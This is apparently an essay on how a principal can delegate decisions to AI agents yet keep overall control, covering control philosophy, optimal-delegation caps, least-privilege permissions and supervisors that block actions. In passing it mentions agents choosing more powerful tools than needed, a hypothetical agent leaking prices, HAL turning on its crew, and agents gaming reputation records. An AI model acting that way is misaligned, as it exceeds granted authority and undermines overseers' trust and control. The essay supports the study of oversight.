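# Delegating operational control to machines while keeping overall control through system design

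## What is handed over, what is kept, and why delegation need not reduce control

Delegation to machines means letting a device or program make decisions that a person would otherwise make. The practice is old and mostly unremarkable. A thermostat turns the boiler on and off and an autopilot holds an aircraft on its heading, while the people who rely on them still consider themselves in charge of the temperature and the flight. People now delegate much larger tasks, such as writing software or buying goods, to AI systems that act for hours without a human decision. Those who deploy these systems usually claim, as a thermostat's owner would, that the result is still under their control because they set the system's limits, watch what it does, can stop it, and can change any of these arrangements.

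One objection is that someone who no longer makes the decisions has given up control of them, whatever they arranged beforehand. If that were right, system design could not prevent the loss, and the only question about delegation would be how much control a person is willing to lose. Whether the objection holds depends on what control is.

In an invented example, a wholesaler supplies restaurants from a single warehouse. A purchasing clerk used to check the shelves and phone in the orders, but an AI agent now does this work. Every hour the agent reads stock levels and recent sales, forecasts demand, picks suppliers and places orders. It places about two hundred orders a day, and the warehouse manager never sees most of them. But she set the agent's rules. It may buy only from approved suppliers, and it needs her approval for any order above £5,000. A separate program checks each order and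 blocks any that break these rules. The manager gets a report every morning and can suspend all ordering with a switch on her screen. She and the finance director can rewrite the rules at a monthly meeting. She wants customers to find what they need in stock and little food to rot on the shelves.

Economists, control engineers and philosophers have each named parts of such an arrangement, and their terms fit together as follows.

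| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or body that delegates a task and claims to keep overall control | The manager |
| Agent | The machine or AI system that receives the task | The ordering system |
| Control | The capacity to set attainable goals and reliably bring them about | Keeping customers supplied with little waste |
| Operational control | Making the moment-to-moment decisions in a task | Choosing what to buy, when and from whom |
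| Overall control | The capacity to determine what the whole arrangement does, including its limits, its goals and whether it continues | Setting the rules, changing them, ending the arrangement |
| Delegation set | The actions from which the agent is free to choose | Orders up to £5,000 from approved suppliers |
| Supervisor | A person or mechanism that watches the agent and can block some of its actions | The program that checks orders |
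| Uncontrollable event | Something that can happen and that the supervisor cannot block | A supplier's lorry breaks down |
| Formal authority | The right to decide or to overrule | The manager's right to cancel an order |
| Real authority | Effective influence over the decision | Whoever's judgement in fact settles what the warehouse buys |
| Nominal control | Formal authority that its holder could not use to change the outcome | A right to cancel orders that she hears about only after delivery |

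The manager has handed over operational control, and the dispute is about whether she can have kept overall control. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a software project with a similar division of control. Its operator let AI agents write the code and do much of the technical review. She kept the decisions about which of their findings and lessons became a lasting part of the project and which code went live, and she kept the live data out of their reach. She exercised control at the few points where an agent's output became permanent or had consequences, rather than inspecting the work line by line. This meant she could leave most coding decisions unexamined, but she had to know what each reviewing mechanism had looked at and what its verdict could support.

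### Control as a capacity

*Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) argues that the idea that delegating control means losing it rests on a mistake about control. The paper is about military robots, but it starts with tennis. A beginner has to look at the racket to hit the ball, while a good player doesn't. Bodily routines handle the details, as they do when we type a PIN or walk down the street, and conscious attention is free for something else. Nobody would say that the good player has lost control of her swing. More control, in the paper's words, "results in less controlling", because the player has become better at the whole practice and no longer needs to watch the racket.

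Delegation need not reduce control, because controlling something is different from having control over it, though ordinary speech confuses the two. Controlling is an activity, such as watching, checking or correcting, while control is a capacity that a person can have without doing any controlling. An adult walking along a pavement does not separately steer her legs, because her mastery of walking is itself control over her steps. A person can also do the controlling without having control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio imagine a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night and finds out in the morning that thieves robbed it from underneath. Someone who cannot play tennis and stares very hard at the incoming ball is in the same position.

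They soon set the guard aside, because their argument needs only the other half of the distinction, control without controlling. But she may be the more useful example for anyone judging a delegation to an AI agent. A principal can perform every visible act of oversight and still have no influence on the outcome, because those acts are directed at the wrong place. If the morning report leaves out the source of the trouble in the warehouse, the manager can read every line and have no more influence than the guard.

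The same distinction applies to machines. The lights in Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's office corridor come on automatically when somebody walks in. The staff no longer flip a switch, but they have handed over only the activity of controlling the lights. Because the lights no longer stay on when people are lazy or forgetful, the department arguably has more control over its energy use than it had with a switch on the wall. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish a stronger claim, that handing over the activity may increase control, from a weaker one, that it need not reduce control. They don't choose between the two, since either is enough to refute the idea that delegating means losing control. Both claims are about what can happen, not what does happen in a given office or warehouse.

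One objection to comparing a robot with a forearm is that people know their own bodies in a way nobody knows a machine. The authors reply that bodies malfunction too, and that people are often ignorant of what moves them. Their examples are Freudian slips and experiments in which words associated with old age supposedly made people walk more slowly without noticing. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute these experiments, and make the point conditional on the results being sound. They add that machines might even fail more predictably than bodies, since people designed the machines. This last claim is less convincing now, because although it is reasonable for corridor lights, it is much less so for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a specification that someone wrote.

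### What it takes to keep overall control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio write that delegation is nothing to fear "as long as we maintain control over the whole system". For the lights, they think this requires a decision procedure that is reversible and includes the people concerned. The department decided in a meeting to install automatic lighting, and it could undo the decision at a later meeting or call one for the purpose. If university administrators had imposed the lights without giving the staff any say, the staff would have no control over them. This would be true even if the staff liked the lights and the lights suited them perfectly, because having control means influencing whether you get what you want.

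One could also ask for a button that turns off the automatic system and brings back the manual one. In the paper's view, the lights probably don't need it. If a guest objected that some other system would save more energy, the staff could hardly answer that they have no control over the matter because the wall has no off button. They could raise it at the next department meeting, which already gives them some control.

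The authors reach a different conclusion about armed drones. A political leader who has access to the procedure that approved sending autonomous drones to war may well be responsible for what they do, since responsibility can rest on a past approval. But control has to exist in the present, so if there is no shutdown button, the authors think one may no longer be able to say that she controls the drones.

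Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say only that overall control takes different forms in different social and technical settings, and they admit that exact criteria are hard to give. Time and damage seem to explain most of the difference between what lights and drones need. Bad lighting wastes some electricity and irritates people until the next department meeting, but a faulty armed drone can kill before the next cabinet meeting, and no later vote undoes that. A right to reverse a decision gives control only if it can be used in time to prevent the harm. The warehouse lies somewhere between the two. A monthly meeting is frequent enough for dropping a supplier whose tomatoes disappoint, but too infrequent to stop an agent that has started buying fish every hour at just under £5,000 a time. So the manager needs the switch as well as the meeting, and she needs the switch more if the agent can place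 many orders before she notices a problem.

The lights are also an easy case because the staff use the system and are happy with it, which the paper concedes in a footnote is part of the example's appeal. People rarely test their control over things that please them. The department would find out how much control it had when the lights began to serve somebody else's purposes, and by then that control might depend on who had the wiring diagram.

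Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also name two risks that make direct, conscious control preferable. Routines that run without attention may conflict with the person's general goals, or outsiders may take control of those routines and use them against the person's interests. The first risk would arise in the warehouse if the agent kept filling the freezers with fish after the wholesaler had decided to leave the fish trade. The second would arise if a supplier worked out how the agent compares offers and wrote its price list to win every time. Their opening example, the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a case of the first risk, because HAL turns on the crew to continue the mission in its own way and no outsider is involved.

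These two exceptions are best read as matters of degree. A principal who wants to delegate has to bring the reasons for worry down to a level that suits the task. Read strictly, the exceptions would forbid nearly all delegation to AI agents, which is plainly not their purpose. An agent that reads messages from strangers, and whose training nobody fully understands, nearly always gives its principal some reason to worry about both.

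### The control paradox

In *Are drones out of control?*, a short essay for a general audience, Di Nucci (2016) later defended the stronger claim that delegating control normally increases it, whether one delegates to a person or to a system. His example is a bicycle lock. While he writes in his office, his bicycle stands locked in the courtyard, and he neither watches it nor thinks about it. The lock guards the bicycle better than he could, so he has more control over it than if he stood next to it all day, and he also gets his work done. He compares this with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls choosing not to choose, as when a patient lets an expert decide. The patient has still made a choice, and often a good one.

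Di Nucci (2020) named the pattern in the book that followed, *The Control Paradox*. He observed that people fear machines are taking control, yet often introduce those same machines to get more control over some task. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) quotes his central statement: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". Di Nucci argues that software is better at controlling than people are, so anyone who really cares about control over traffic, for example, must let the software drive. He also applies the idea to politics, where citizens hand power to representatives to govern themselves better, and many then feel they have no power left.

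The paradox disappears once two senses of "control" are separated. People give up operational control and hope to gain control over the result, and they can have less of the first and more of the second without contradiction. The remaining claim, that people normally delegate to something that does the job better, is a factual one and open to doubt. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio had themselves noted in 2014 that people may delegate for other reasons, such as commercial pressure. If the wholesaler brought in the agent because it cost less than the clerk, the purchase is not evidence that the agent orders better. A delegate can also be better at one part of a job and worse at another. This doesn't matter with a bicycle lock, because the owner only wants it to keep the bicycle in place, and it does that better than the owner could. But the ordering agent may be better than the clerk at forecasting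 the demand for onions and worse at noticing that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, which the clerk might have heard on the phone.

Di Nucci had reservations about drones, though he did not think they concerned control. The United States government estimated that its strikes from 2009 to 2015, including some by manned aircraft, killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians; other estimates of civilian deaths run to 800. He assumed that many of these people would have lived if the country had not had armed drones, because sending soldiers would have been politically too difficult. A government can thus order more strikes because it has firmer control over each one. Having an agent that is precise and easy to use changes what a principal decides to do, and a principal who looks only at how well the agent performs will miss this.

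*Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses "control paradox" for a different problem, in which adding more technology to control an AI system may make the system so complex that regulators can hardly judge whether the control works. Di Nucci's paradox gives people a reason to delegate, whereas this one is a warning about the limits, monitors and switches that are supposed to make delegation safe. Both can apply to the same warehouse.

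### Setting goals and getting them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on losing control of AI seldom say what people would lose, and they offer a more exact definition of control than the everyday one used so far. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that are plausibly within reach and not already certain to come about, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody desires. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise by wishing for it, because it comes anyway, and nobody controls whether they win an honest lottery, because no method of winning is reliable. Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals an entity, which may be a person, a company or a looser group, and they call whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system.

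On this definition, control is primarily about outcomes. The manager keeps control if she can still decide what the warehouse should hold and make sure it is stocked that way, and making the agent obey is one way to do this. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, if a machine disrupts something they depend on. An assessment of control can also be wrong if the list of goals is incomplete. An agent that keeps the shelves full while passing the wholesaler's prices to a competitor satisfies every goal the manager wrote down. Chin and colleagues allow for unstated goals, and these are often the ones that cause trouble when work is delegated.

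They argue that an entity needs four things to be in control. One is the ability to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop making sense. Their example is a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can change route, book a later flight or drop the trip, and each choice saves something more important than the original plan. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned road loses both the flight and the holiday. Similarly, the warehouse manager must be able to change what she asks of the agent when half the restaurants close for the winter.

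The second requirement is a working control loop: sensing the situation, deciding what to do, acting, and then sensing again. A delegation has at least two such loops. The agent runs a fast one to manage the shelves, and the manager runs a slow one to oversee the agent. She monitors the agent through the morning report and acts through the rules and the switch. Either loop can fail while the other keeps working.

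The third is what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in the surroundings. A heating system lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it is strong enough but its owner has set it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish the variety a system has from the variety it will actually use. The ordering agent, for example, could buy enough to cover a sudden shortage but will not exceed its £5,000 limit. Variety also depends on how often a system can respond. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot control it, however strong the boiler. This helps explain the contrast between lights and drones, since a department meeting is like a thermostat with a very long interval between readings, which is adequate for corridor lights but not for weapons.

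The fourth requirement is that the goals of the parts be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. In their usage, two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other otherwise. A delivery company and its drivers need aligned goals only where those goals affect each other. The company does not need drivers who care about its market share, and it can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar after work.

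The last two requirements are in tension. Rules that keep a part aligned usually rule out some of its possible responses, while freedom to respond gives it more ways to go wrong. Chin and colleagues interpret Di Nucci's paradox this way. An institution that directs its researchers too closely keeps them in line but loses the solutions it hired them to find, so it may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep what it wants at a higher one.

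Chin and colleagues make the idea of levels precise with a function *f* that takes a goal *g* and a system *s*, where *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity controls the goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. The answer can differ between goals, so an entity can lack or lose control of a sub-goal while still controlling the larger goal. The delivery company does not set and get the goals that belong to driving, such as how to take a bend or unload the parcels, but it still gets its parcels delivered on time. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without controlling each sheep.

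Loss of control can also spread upwards. If one driver skids off the road, the company sends another truck, but if an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company loses control of its deliveries too. According to Chin and colleagues, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got the passengers to New York, though late. Spare capacity at the level above, such as an extra truck, compartment or lifeboat seat, stops a failure from spreading upwards. The wholesaler with a week's stock and a second supplier can absorb a bad lettuce order, but not a morning when the agent gets every order wrong in the same way. That is more likely when a single agent places all the orders than when a room full of clerks does.

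Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio insist that control is a capacity and not an activity, which Chin and colleagues seem to contradict when they call being in control "an active state" in which someone or something has to be performing actions. The "something" removes most of the conflict, because the agent can do the acting, but the principal still has to set and reset goals and do some checking. Van de Poel and Sand draw on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who asked what it takes for a person to see to it that something happens, as opposed to its merely happening. The person must be satisfied that a process is at work that will bring it about, check from time to time that this is still so, and alter or replace the process when it no longer seems likely to succeed.

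Goodin was writing about responsibility, but the three steps also describe fairly well the work left to a principal who keeps overall control. They also show where the comparison with walking misleads. A walker notices a slip at once without having arranged to, whereas a manager learns of her agent's mistake only if someone has built a report that would show it and she still reads that report. If she stops reading it, she can still intervene but has no way of knowing when she should.

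### Control by degrees

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, treats control as a matter of degree along several dimensions, rather than as something a principal either has or lacks with respect to a given goal. Control can be more or less direct. A driver controls a car by turning the wheel, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur controls it by asking. Most people can raise an arm at will but can improve a bad mood only indirectly, with jazz or a run in the forest. Control can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of conditions under which it holds. A skilled driver can control the car in bad weather and when tired, while a poor driver can do so only in good conditions.

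Nyholm then lists five further aspects of control. The first is whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions. Philosophers call this tracking when the thing's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. (A companion condition, tracing, requires that at least one human understand the system and be able to answer properly for what it does.) The other four aspects are how well one understands the thing, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. A person who had all five fully and robustly would have the greatest possible control. Usually people have some of each, and the aspects are spread among several people.

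The list gives a mixed picture for the warehouse. The manager's control was already indirect when the clerk placed the orders, and replacing the clerk with an agent did not make it much more so. Robustness may have improved for a busy Saturday night but worsened for a week unlike any the agent has encountered. Monitoring has probably improved, since software logs everything, which clerks don't do. Understanding has very likely got worse. The clerk could explain why she had bought so many leeks, but some AI systems, as Nyholm notes, are black boxes to their users. The manager can switch the agent off, but she shares the power to rewrite its rules with the finance director, and any knowledge of its inner workings is held by the company that sold it.

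This makes it harder to defend the claim that delegating normally increases control. Nyholm gives no way to weigh gains in one dimension of control against losses in another, and it is hard to see where one would come from. If the manager gains robustness and monitoring but loses understanding, there may be no fact about whether she has more control than before. The weaker claim, that delegating need not reduce control, is easier to defend. It requires only saying which losses matter for the goal at hand and showing that the arrangement makes up for them.

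### How far the argument reaches

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are right that delegation and control are compatible, and nothing in the later work retracts this. The corridor lights and the bicycle lock are both counterexamples to the initial thought that whoever stops deciding stops controlling, and either is enough to refute it. But showing that delegation and control can go together is no evidence that they do in a particular case. The conclusion depends on the principal keeping overall control, so the question for any real arrangement is whether the principal does.

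The lights meet this condition with almost no effort. When they fail, everybody can see that the corridor is dark. The failure does little harm, fixing it can wait for a meeting, and nobody stands to gain by tampering with the sensor. Very little of this applies to an agent that spends money two hundred times a day in a market where many people want that money. The claim that delegating to a system is no different from delegating to a person also looks doubtful for present AI agents. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), managers rely on professional upbringing, shared unspoken knowledge and conversation to keep subordinates on course, and none of these is reliably available with an AI agent.

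Whether "we" keep control also depends on who "we" are. Chin and colleagues argue that one has to say who is in control and at what level. The department controls its lights, but a member who always loses the vote controls nothing, despite taking part in a reversible decision procedure. Similarly, the wholesaler as a company might have excellent control over its purchasing while the manager, whose name is on the arrangement, has almost none. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against this under the name "moral crumple zone", where an organisation places human experts in a chain of delegation without meaningful control over the outcome, merely to absorb the liability. It also points out that overseers who get too many requests for approval may end up approving out of habit. Suppose the wholesaler lowers the limit from £5,000 to £200, so that most of the day's orders now need the manager's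 approval. Her real authority may have shrunk even though her formal authority has grown, because she used to look properly at the three or four large orders a day and now clicks through all of them.

Whether she controls what the warehouse buys therefore depends on details that the general argument leaves open, such as how much discretion the limits give the agent and what the checking program can guarantee when it can only block orders. She has to know enough to use the authority she has kept. Stopping the agent helps her only if somebody can then do its work, and the agent's aims have to change when hers do. It also matters a great deal who can alter the limits. If the wholesaler adds a second agent to set prices and a third to plan deliveries, control over each of them may not amount to control over the business.

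## How much discretion to give the agent

The warehouse manager set the agent's limit at £5,000 an order, but she could have chosen £500 or £50,000. Economists treat this choice as the problem of optimal delegation, which Bengt Holmström posed in 1977. A principal has to rely on an agent that knows more than she does about the circumstances of each decision but wants a somewhat different result. She cannot pay the agent for choosing well or fine it for choosing badly. Her only tool is the delegation set, which she has to fix in advance. A smaller set limits how far the agent can follow its own preferences, but also how much it can use its knowledge.

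### The standard case

Suppose the agent orders salmon once a week, and the restaurants need between 0 and 100 crates. Let *t* be the right order as a fraction of 100 crates, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent can work out *t* from bookings and sales, but the manager does not know it. The agent's preferred order is *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, perhaps because its developers scored it on empty shelves and ignored waste. If *b* = 0.2 and the agent is free to choose, it will order 20 crates too many every week. The manager's loss is the square of the difference between the order and *t*, so her loss is four times as large when the order is off by 20 crates as when it is off by 10.

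If she fixes the order in advance, the best choice is 1/2, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the agent choose any order, every order is wrong by *b*, and the average squared error is *b*², or 0.040. So an agent that knows the need but overshoots by 20 crates does better than a manager who has to guess.

A cap does better still. Under a cap *c*, the agent orders *t* + *b* as long as that is below *c*, and otherwise orders *c*. The manager loses *b*² in the weeks when *t* is below *c* − *b*, and (*c* − *t*)² in the rest. Averaging over all values of *t* gives an expected loss of

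L(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + ∫ (*c* − *t*)² d*t*, with the integral running from *c* − *b* to 1,

which works out as *b*²*c* − (2/3)*b*³ + (1/3)(1 − *c*)³. The derivative with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. The best cap is therefore 80 crates when *b* is 0.2, and the expected loss falls to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, or about 0.029.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, offer a way to interpret this result. The best cap is the order the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had reached the cap. The agent reaches a cap of 80 whenever the need is 60 crates or more, and the average need in those weeks is 80.

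Holmström proved that in this setting no other delegation set beats the cap. A gap in the middle, for example, doesn't help. If the manager bans orders between 30 and 50 crates, an agent that wants 35 rounds down to 30, which suits her, but an agent that wants 45 rounds up to 50. These changes cancel out on average, so the gap only makes the orders more scattered. A cap helps because it only lowers orders, which counters the agent's bias toward ordering too much.

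| Bias *b* | Best cap | Weeks in which the agent orders what it wants | Loss with best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with one fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Full discretion is worse than a fixed order once the bias passes about 0.29, but with the right cap, delegating is worthwhile until the bias reaches 1/2. At that point the agent wants at least 50 crates even when the restaurants need none. The best cap is also 50, so the agent orders 50 every week even though it knows the need perfectly. The manager would have ordered the same amount without the agent, so its discretion no longer has any value.

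Below that point, a biased agent can be well worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating particular kinds of problems to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if its better information or wider reach brings enough benefit.

### Where a single cap falls short

The proof that a cap is best uses the assumption that all levels of need are equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found more general conditions under which the best delegation set is an interval, and these hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. But it is easy to find cases where a cap is not best. In one from Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, adapted here to salmon orders, the right order is either 40 crates or 90, with equal probability, and the agent always wants 10 too many. If the manager allows only orders of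 40 and 90, the agent picks the right one every time. The best cap, 90, still lets the agent order 50 when 40 is right.

Anesi and Seidmann's *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009) shows that gaps like this are typical when only a limited number of situations can arise. It compares the principal to a judge and the agent to a jury that is too keen to reach a verdict. If jurors think the defendant may have committed murder but definitely not manslaughter, the judge's instructions forbid them to compromise on manslaughter. As the number of possible situations grows, the best set approaches Holmström's interval.

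Gaps can also make an agent work harder. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the circumstances, as a clerk would by phoning round the restaurants. When the agent's bias is small, the best delegation set leaves out the choice it would make if it learned nothing, which makes staying ignorant worse for it. For some levels of required effort, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because she can then remove the agent's preferred uninformed choice and keep her own. The most useful bias is small, at most about 0.045 in their main example.

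When an agent makes several decisions, the manager can also limit them jointly. If the agent's bias is 1/2 or more, separate caps on salmon and cod leave it no useful discretion over either, but *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a shared budget can preserve some. Suppose the needs for the two fish are independent and the agent may order 100 crates in total. It will use the whole budget every week because it wants more of both. But its bias is the same for each fish, so the bias doesn't affect how it divides the crates, which depends on what it knows about the relative need. The manager's expected loss is half what it would be with two fixed orders of 50.

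### When the principal does not know the odds

The manager can work out a cap of 80 crates only if she knows how often each level of need occurs. For a new product or a new city, she may not know this. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preferences of the standard case but assumes the principal knows only that *t* lies between 0 and 1 and judges each rule by its loss at the worst possible *t*.

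By this standard, no fixed rule can guarantee a loss below *b*² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. If the agent's order varies with the need, then at some level of need the agent orders what it wants or more, and the manager loses at least *b*². If the order never varies, the best she can do is fix it at 1/2, which is off by 1/2 when the need is 0 or 1, for a loss of 1/4. The best rule is therefore full delegation, meaning any order up to 100 crates, when *b* is at most 1/2, and no delegation when *b* is larger.

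The cap at 1 − *b* has the same worst-case loss as full delegation, *b*², and it does better on average if all levels of need are equally likely. A manager who only partly trusts that assumption loses nothing on either measure by keeping the cap.

The principal can improve the guarantee by letting a lottery pick the delegation set. When *b* = 1/2, for example, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. Suppose instead that the agent must order exactly 1/4 with probability 1/3, and may order anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The fixed order does well when the need *t* is low and badly when it is high, while the interval does the opposite. The expected loss is 1/3 × 1/16 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 3/16 at *t* = 0 and 1/3 × 9/16 + 2/3 × 0 = 3/16 at *t* = 1. It is no higher at any other level of need, so the lottery lowers the worst-case expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

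The best rule of all has a default order that is always available, a gap just above it, and in some draws a further interval whose lower and upper limits are random. At *b* = 1/2, the default is about 41 crates, orders between 41 and 59 are never available, and the worst-case loss is about 0.166. The gap holds the agent to the default. In a week when nobody needs salmon, the agent wants 50 crates and would take 45 if allowed, but no available order is closer to 50 than 41. He and colleagues compare this to the way firms approve investment, where a division can carry on with its routine spending, but a large project has to clear a hurdle before it gets a much bigger budget and some freedom over how to use it.

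The best rule also depends on what the principal knows. If she knows the average need but nothing else about how likely different needs are, Jia finds that she should draw a cap at random, show it to the agent, and let it choose freely below that. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) find in *Prior-Free Delegation* that when the principal knows nothing about how the needs for different products are distributed or related, and preferences are similar across products, she can do no better than delegate each one separately. The shared budget for salmon and cod, which linked the two decisions, helped because the manager knew that the needs for the two were independent.

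Few principals should set their limits by lottery. The improved guarantee is an average over draws, and a single draw can be far worse. If the restaurants need 100 crates in a week when the lottery draws 25, the loss is 9/16, more than twice the 1/4 that the manager was trying to avoid. This may be tolerable for salmon, which she orders every week, but an average does not protect her in a decision that she makes once and cannot reverse. The gain also nearly vanishes when the bias is modest. At *b* = 0.2, the best random rule lowers the worst-case loss from 0.0400 to 0.0393. The default and the hurdle are the more useful parts of the result, since many organisations already have both.

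### Caps and permissions for AI agents

A spending limit on an AI agent is the same kind of cap. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes adjusting such limits to an agent's reputation. Agents that have earned little trust would face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while agents with good records would work with little intervention. This agrees with the rule that a less biased agent should get a higher cap, as long as reputation is a good measure of bias. The paper warns that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Such a record is weak evidence of how the agent would use a higher limit.

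Software engineers usually start from another rule, least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated in 1975. In their version, quoted in *SkillScope* (2026), a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Even when applied perfectly, this rule can give a biased agent too much freedom, because it removes only the powers that a job does not need, whereas the best cap under optimal delegation also removes some that it does. The restaurants need more than 80 crates in one week out of five, but the manager forbids such orders because the agent would also place them in weeks when the need was lower.

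According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), applying it to an agent means deciding which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent has chosen, what recipient or amount it may enter, how much data it gets back, and how much authority it may hand to a sub-agent. For the ordering agent, permission to use the purchasing tool for £900 of cod from one supplier is much narrower than general access to the tool.

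Such narrow permissions used to be impractical. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies gave people permissions by role because nobody could issue a new set for every task. An AI agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. The agent cannot misuse a credential that it never received. But a person or program still has to determine what the task requires, and often the agent has that information and the principal doesn't. If the program refuses an order that the restaurants need, it harms the manager in the same way as a low cap does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

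Most organisations are far from this ideal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. It explains that excess permissions persist because most of the people who hold them never use them. An AI agent, however, may well use them. The paper also cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to make agents choose a more powerful tool only as a last resort, using instructions in the prompt and further training. Both methods aim to make the agent less biased, and neither removes any action from its delegation set.

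A task doesn't always have a single least set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For about 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to a company's mail, files and calendars, more than one set of permissions was minimal, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Ranking the alternatives by severity often doesn't show which is safer, since Microsoft's own scale puts a permission that reaches 355 endpoints, or points of access, on the same level as one that reaches 11. Somebody has to judge which set's excess access would do less harm in the particular business.

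An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that authority shrink at each step, which it calls privilege attenuation. If the ordering agent hires a fish-buying agent, it may pass on only those of its rights that are needed to buy fish. A hacker who takes over the fish buyer then gets no access to the vegetable budget. The paper also proposes "meta-permissions", which govern what rights an agent may pass on, and a way to cancel permissions throughout the chain if one agent starts behaving suspiciously. For sensitive tasks, agents would have access only while the task lasts.

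Meta-permissions matter because an agent that sets another agent's limits does so according to its own preferences. An ordering agent that prefers to order 20 crates too many has no reason to give the fish buyer a cap that would prevent this. Attenuation guarantees that the fish buyer has no more power than the agent that hired it, but not that its limits suit the manager. If the ordering agent hires ten fish buyers and each stays within its own limit, their combined orders may still exceed what the manager meant to allow.

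### What the theory takes for granted

The calculations assume that the principal knows the agent's bias at least roughly, but developers can't directly read an AI agent's bias as a number. If the manager sets a cap of 80 crates for a bias of 0.2 and the agent turns out to have none, her loss is only 0.003. But if the bias is 0.4, her loss is 0.088, slightly more than with a fixed order. Setting the cap too low also increases her loss. A cap of 60 crates suits a bias of 0.4, but with a bias of 0.2 it gives an expected loss of 0.040, the same as having no cap.

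He and colleagues show that if the principal knows only an upper bound on the agent's bias, the random rule designed for that bound still gives the best guarantee. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a principal who dislikes large errors strongly enough should give every agent the same cap rather than offer different terms to sort them.

But in both cases the principal needs some idea of which way the agent is biased. An upper limit won't correct an agent that tends to order too little salmon. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a worse possibility, an AI that may want either to help or to hurt its designer, and examines how restricting its information and discretion can limit the damage. A hostile agent can use its superior knowledge against the principal, so she has to judge a delegation set by the worst thing the agent could do with it.

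Another assumption is that the principal can list the possible actions and rank them by size. This works for order quantities but not for the emails that an agent might send to suppliers. The manager can forbid payments above £5,000, but she cannot list every sentence that might commit the wholesaler to a year's supply of salmon. The standard case also involves only one decision. If the agent can order every hour, a cap of 80 crates per order still lets it buy 160 crates with two orders, so the manager has to limit the total as well.

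Finally, the theory assumes that the agent stays within its delegation set. In practice, the manager needs a program that checks each order and can block any above the 80-crate cap before it reaches the supplier.

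## What a supervisor can guarantee by blocking actions

A program that checks orders can enforce the 80-crate cap because no order reaches a supplier without passing through it. Other rules are harder to enforce this way. To ensure there is never more fish than the cold room can hold, the program has to account for lorries already on the road, which it cannot turn back.

In the 1980s, control engineers worked out exactly which rules a program, called a supervisor, can enforce when it can block only some events. The basic result comes from Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). Their theory covers any process that moves from one distinct event to the next, such as a factory line or a communication network. The supervisor observes each event and then decides which controllable events to block. It cannot block uncontrollable events, such as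 a machine breaking down or a message getting lost.

### Which rules are enforceable

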